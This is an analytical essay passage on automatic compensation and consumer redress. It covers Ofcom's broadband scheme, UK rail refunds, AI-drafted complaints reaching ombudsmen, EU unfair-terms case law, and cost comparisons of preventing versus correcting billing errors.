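In April 2019, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, launched a voluntary scheme in which phone and broadband companies pay customers for late repairs, missed engineer appointments and late starts to a service. Customers must report a loss of service but do not have to claim the money. Before the scheme, only about one in seven affected customers received compensation, according to the Communications Consumer Panel's *Broadband and landline auto-compensation from Monday 1 April* (2019).

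The first five companies paid £20.7 million in the second half of 2019. Ofcom estimates that all companies together paid about £8 million in an equivalent period before the scheme. The number of payments changed much less than the total amount paid.

| Problem | Payments in six months, before the scheme | Payments, July to December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of service | 440,000 | 309,000 |
| Missed appointment | 20,000 | 59,000 |
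| Late start to service | 80,000 | 228,000 |
| All | 540,000 | 596,000 |

The average payment rose from roughly £15 to £35, and the scheme also seems to have reached many people who would otherwise have received nothing. The total rose by only about 10%, but the earlier figure for loss of service includes payments for faults that companies repaired within two working days, so it isn't comparable with the later figure for late repairs. For the other two problems, the number of payments nearly tripled, even though the later figures cover fewer companies.

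Payments were well below the forecast. TelecomTV's *Automatic compensation for broadband and landline users* (2017) gives an expected total of £142 million, about nine times the level at the time. Doubling the 2019 half-year figure gives about £41 million a year. Some large companies had not joined, and service had improved, which may explain part of the gap. Ofcom does not report what share of eligible customers the companies paid after the launch, so we don't know how much that share improved on the earlier one in seven.

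Under the scheme, companies paid about 2% of the compensation late, and some stopped paying after 60 days without sending the required warning. The amounts reflect average harm, so a customer who loses more than average still has to ask for the rest. If that request fails, an independent dispute service can help, and Ofcom (2026) has decided to let customers use one after six weeks instead of eight.

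### Automatic rail refunds

Few rail refunds in Great Britain are fully automatic. Many of the passengers who say their compensation was automatic had used a "1-click" claim, in which the train company emails the details and the passenger confirms them. In the 2025 survey, 13% of claimants had used 1-click and 6% said they had not had to do anything.

Even the 6% figure is probably too high. It amounts to nearly 3% of all eligible passengers, but fully automatic refunds were available only on smartcards from one company, c2c, and only 2% of eligible passengers were travelling with c2c.

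The survey gives only indirect evidence that making claims easier gets more people paid. Passengers with advance single tickets, which many 1-click schemes cover, claimed for 75% of delays, compared with 54% for other single tickets. But people who book in advance may also have more expensive tickets or be more used to managing bookings online.

Better evidence could come from companies that automate refunds for existing customers. Northern's *Delay Repay Performance and Continuous Improvement Report* set September 2026 as the target for automatic refunds to smartcard users, based on their journey records. Transport Focus wants Great British Railways, the planned public rail body, to automate refunds too. Comparing the share of eligible passengers paid before and after automation would show how many had been missing refunds.

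### Complaints written with AI

A train company can calculate a refund from its own records, but many other wrongs are discovered only if someone describes what happened. AI tools can make this easier. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) presents a chatbot for Indian consumers that explains legal language, helps draft complaint letters and guides people through later stages. In the United States, consumers increasingly use ChatGPT to draft complaints, according to research by Sang and Bae that *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) summarises.

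These tools lower k, so they should raise c. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service sees particular benefits for vulnerable people and those who face language barriers. The effect on w is less certain, because a chatbot can organise a patient's arguments for an insurance appeal but can't supply a missing test result. Complaint records alone can mislead, because people who use AI may be more persistent or have better evidence. A fairer test would offer the tool to a random half of a group of complainants and compare how much money each half recovered.

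Complaints bodies already report extra work. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* describes a small sample of cases in which up to a third of the replies to initial assessments appeared to have been written by AI or with heavy help from it. Some replies cited nonexistent laws or past decisions, which caseworkers had to check. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* mentions replies of more than 200 pages to a six-page provisional decision. Wagiet's *AI-generated complaints creating new challenges for financial ombuds in South Africa* (2026) reports similar problems with false information.

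Some complaint numbers have risen sharply, but AI may not be the main reason. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority told Capital Brief that it received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23% in a year. New Zealand's FSCL, a financial ombudsman service, investigated 532 disputes in 2025/26, up 49%. FSCL names AI as one cause, alongside difficult economic conditions.

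In the UK, by contrast, the ombudsman's caseload moved back towards its usual level in 2025/26. The share of complaints that people withdrew or abandoned fell from 35% to 18%, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. The service credits measures that led to complaints with better evidence. Wider use of AI therefore doesn't have to overwhelm a complaints body.

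### When reviewers can't keep up

Making complaints easier to file leads to more corrections only if somebody has time to examine them. Suppose a company's complaints office can examine 100 complaints a month, chosen at random, and the rest expire. Half of the valid complaints it examines succeed, and none of the invalid ones do.

| Situation | Sound complaints | Unsound complaints | Examined | Wrong charges refunded |
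|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 60 | 40 | 100 | 30 |
| Both kinds triple | 180 | 120 | 100 | 30 |
| Unsound complaints grow faster | 180 | 420 | 100 | 15 |
| The office expands to match | 180 | 420 | 600 | 90 |

With a fixed number of reviews, the number of refunds depends on the share of complaints that are valid. In the third row, three times as many wronged customers complain as before, but only half as many get a refund.

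It is easier to expand the capacity to handle claims when records can settle them. Train companies closed 99.1% of compensation claims within 20 working days in 2024–25, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Complaints handling and delay compensation*. A company can usually check a train's arrival time automatically, whereas deciding whether an adviser misled someone about a loan takes judgement.

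An institution may also choose not to expand. A company can have a financial reason to resist, and a better-written complaint doesn't remove it. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 cases in which people contested AI systems. The institutions' responses included denying responsibility, restricting ways to object and delaying. Successes were often partial, and the researchers advise campaigners to keep up the pressure until the institution has made the change it promised.

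### The principle of effectiveness

Under the European Union's principle of effectiveness, national procedures must not make it practically impossible or excessively difficult to exercise rights that come from EU law. Courts therefore consider whether a remedy exists and also the obstacles to using it, such as costs and short deadlines.

The principle has greatly affected consumer contracts. Under a 1993 directive, unfair terms in these contracts do not bind the consumer. In *Océano Grupo* (2000), companies that sold encyclopaedias sued customers in Barcelona under a contract term that allowed it, although none of the customers lived there. The EU's Court of Justice held that a national judge could examine this term on the court's own motion, without a request from the customer. It reasoned that a lawyer may cost more than the sum in dispute and that consumers may not know their rights. These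 are two of the main reasons people don't complain about a wrong charge.

In *Pannon* (2009), the Court required judges to carry out this examination when they have the necessary facts and law. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), it applied similar reasoning to a fast debt-collection procedure. Spanish law had prevented judges from assessing a 29% interest rate on late payments at the start of the procedure unless the borrower objected, and the Court ruled this incompatible with the directive.

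The protection has limits. *Asturcom* (2009) concerned a mobile phone customer who took no part in an arbitration and then missed the deadline to challenge the result. The Court held that the principle of effectiveness did not require judges to make up fully for a consumer's total inaction.

Also, a judge can examine a contract only if the dispute reaches a court. In all four cases, the company had to go to court to collect its money. A billing agent that charges a stored card doesn't need a court, so the customer has to start any dispute. If the agent sent an invoice instead, some customers would still pay a wrong one without reading it, but a customer who did nothing would keep her money unless the company took further steps to collect it.

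### False alarms and unread notices

Automatic payments sometimes go to people who were not harmed. Suppose a company's software flags 75 of 1,000 charges as probable errors, but only 45 of them are wrong. If each charge is $200, refunding all 75 would give away $6,000 by mistake, so it is worth spending $8 to check each one, or $600 in total. If each charge is $10, the mistaken refunds would total only $300, so it is cheaper to pay without checking. Automatic payment is therefore best suited to small, frequent losses, which are also the ones people are least likely to pursue.

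Notices also become less useful when customers get too many. If a company sends one for each of 1,000 charges and 950 are correct, customers may learn to ignore them. If it sends notices only for unusual charges, customers won't be told about errors that look normal.

### When prevention is cheaper

A check before the action costs money every time, whereas most of the cost of correction arises only after a mistake. Prevention therefore becomes more attractive as the error rate rises. The next table compares three options for the $200 charge by the total of the company's costs and the customers' remaining losses.

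| Share of charges that are wrong | Leave the process as it is | Make correction easier | Check every charge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **$1.96** | $2.38 | $8.20 |
| 5% | $9.82 | **$7.90** | $8.98 |
| 10% | $19.64 | $14.80 | **$9.96** |

The first option uses the original billing example, in which each wrong charge leaves a loss of $196.40. Under the second, better notices and extra disputes from customers who owed the money together cost the company $1 per charge. In return, 40% of wronged customers notice and complain, which costs each of them $5. Each of these complaints costs the company $20 to handle, and nine in ten lead to a full refund. The third option is the $8 check, which here finds 90% of mistakes. Under these assumptions, checking first becomes cheaper than easier correction when more than about 5.9% of charges are wrong.

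Prevention is also the better choice when little can be restored, as with a gym class that has ended. If r is close to zero, nearly all of the loss remains even if everyone notices, complains and wins.
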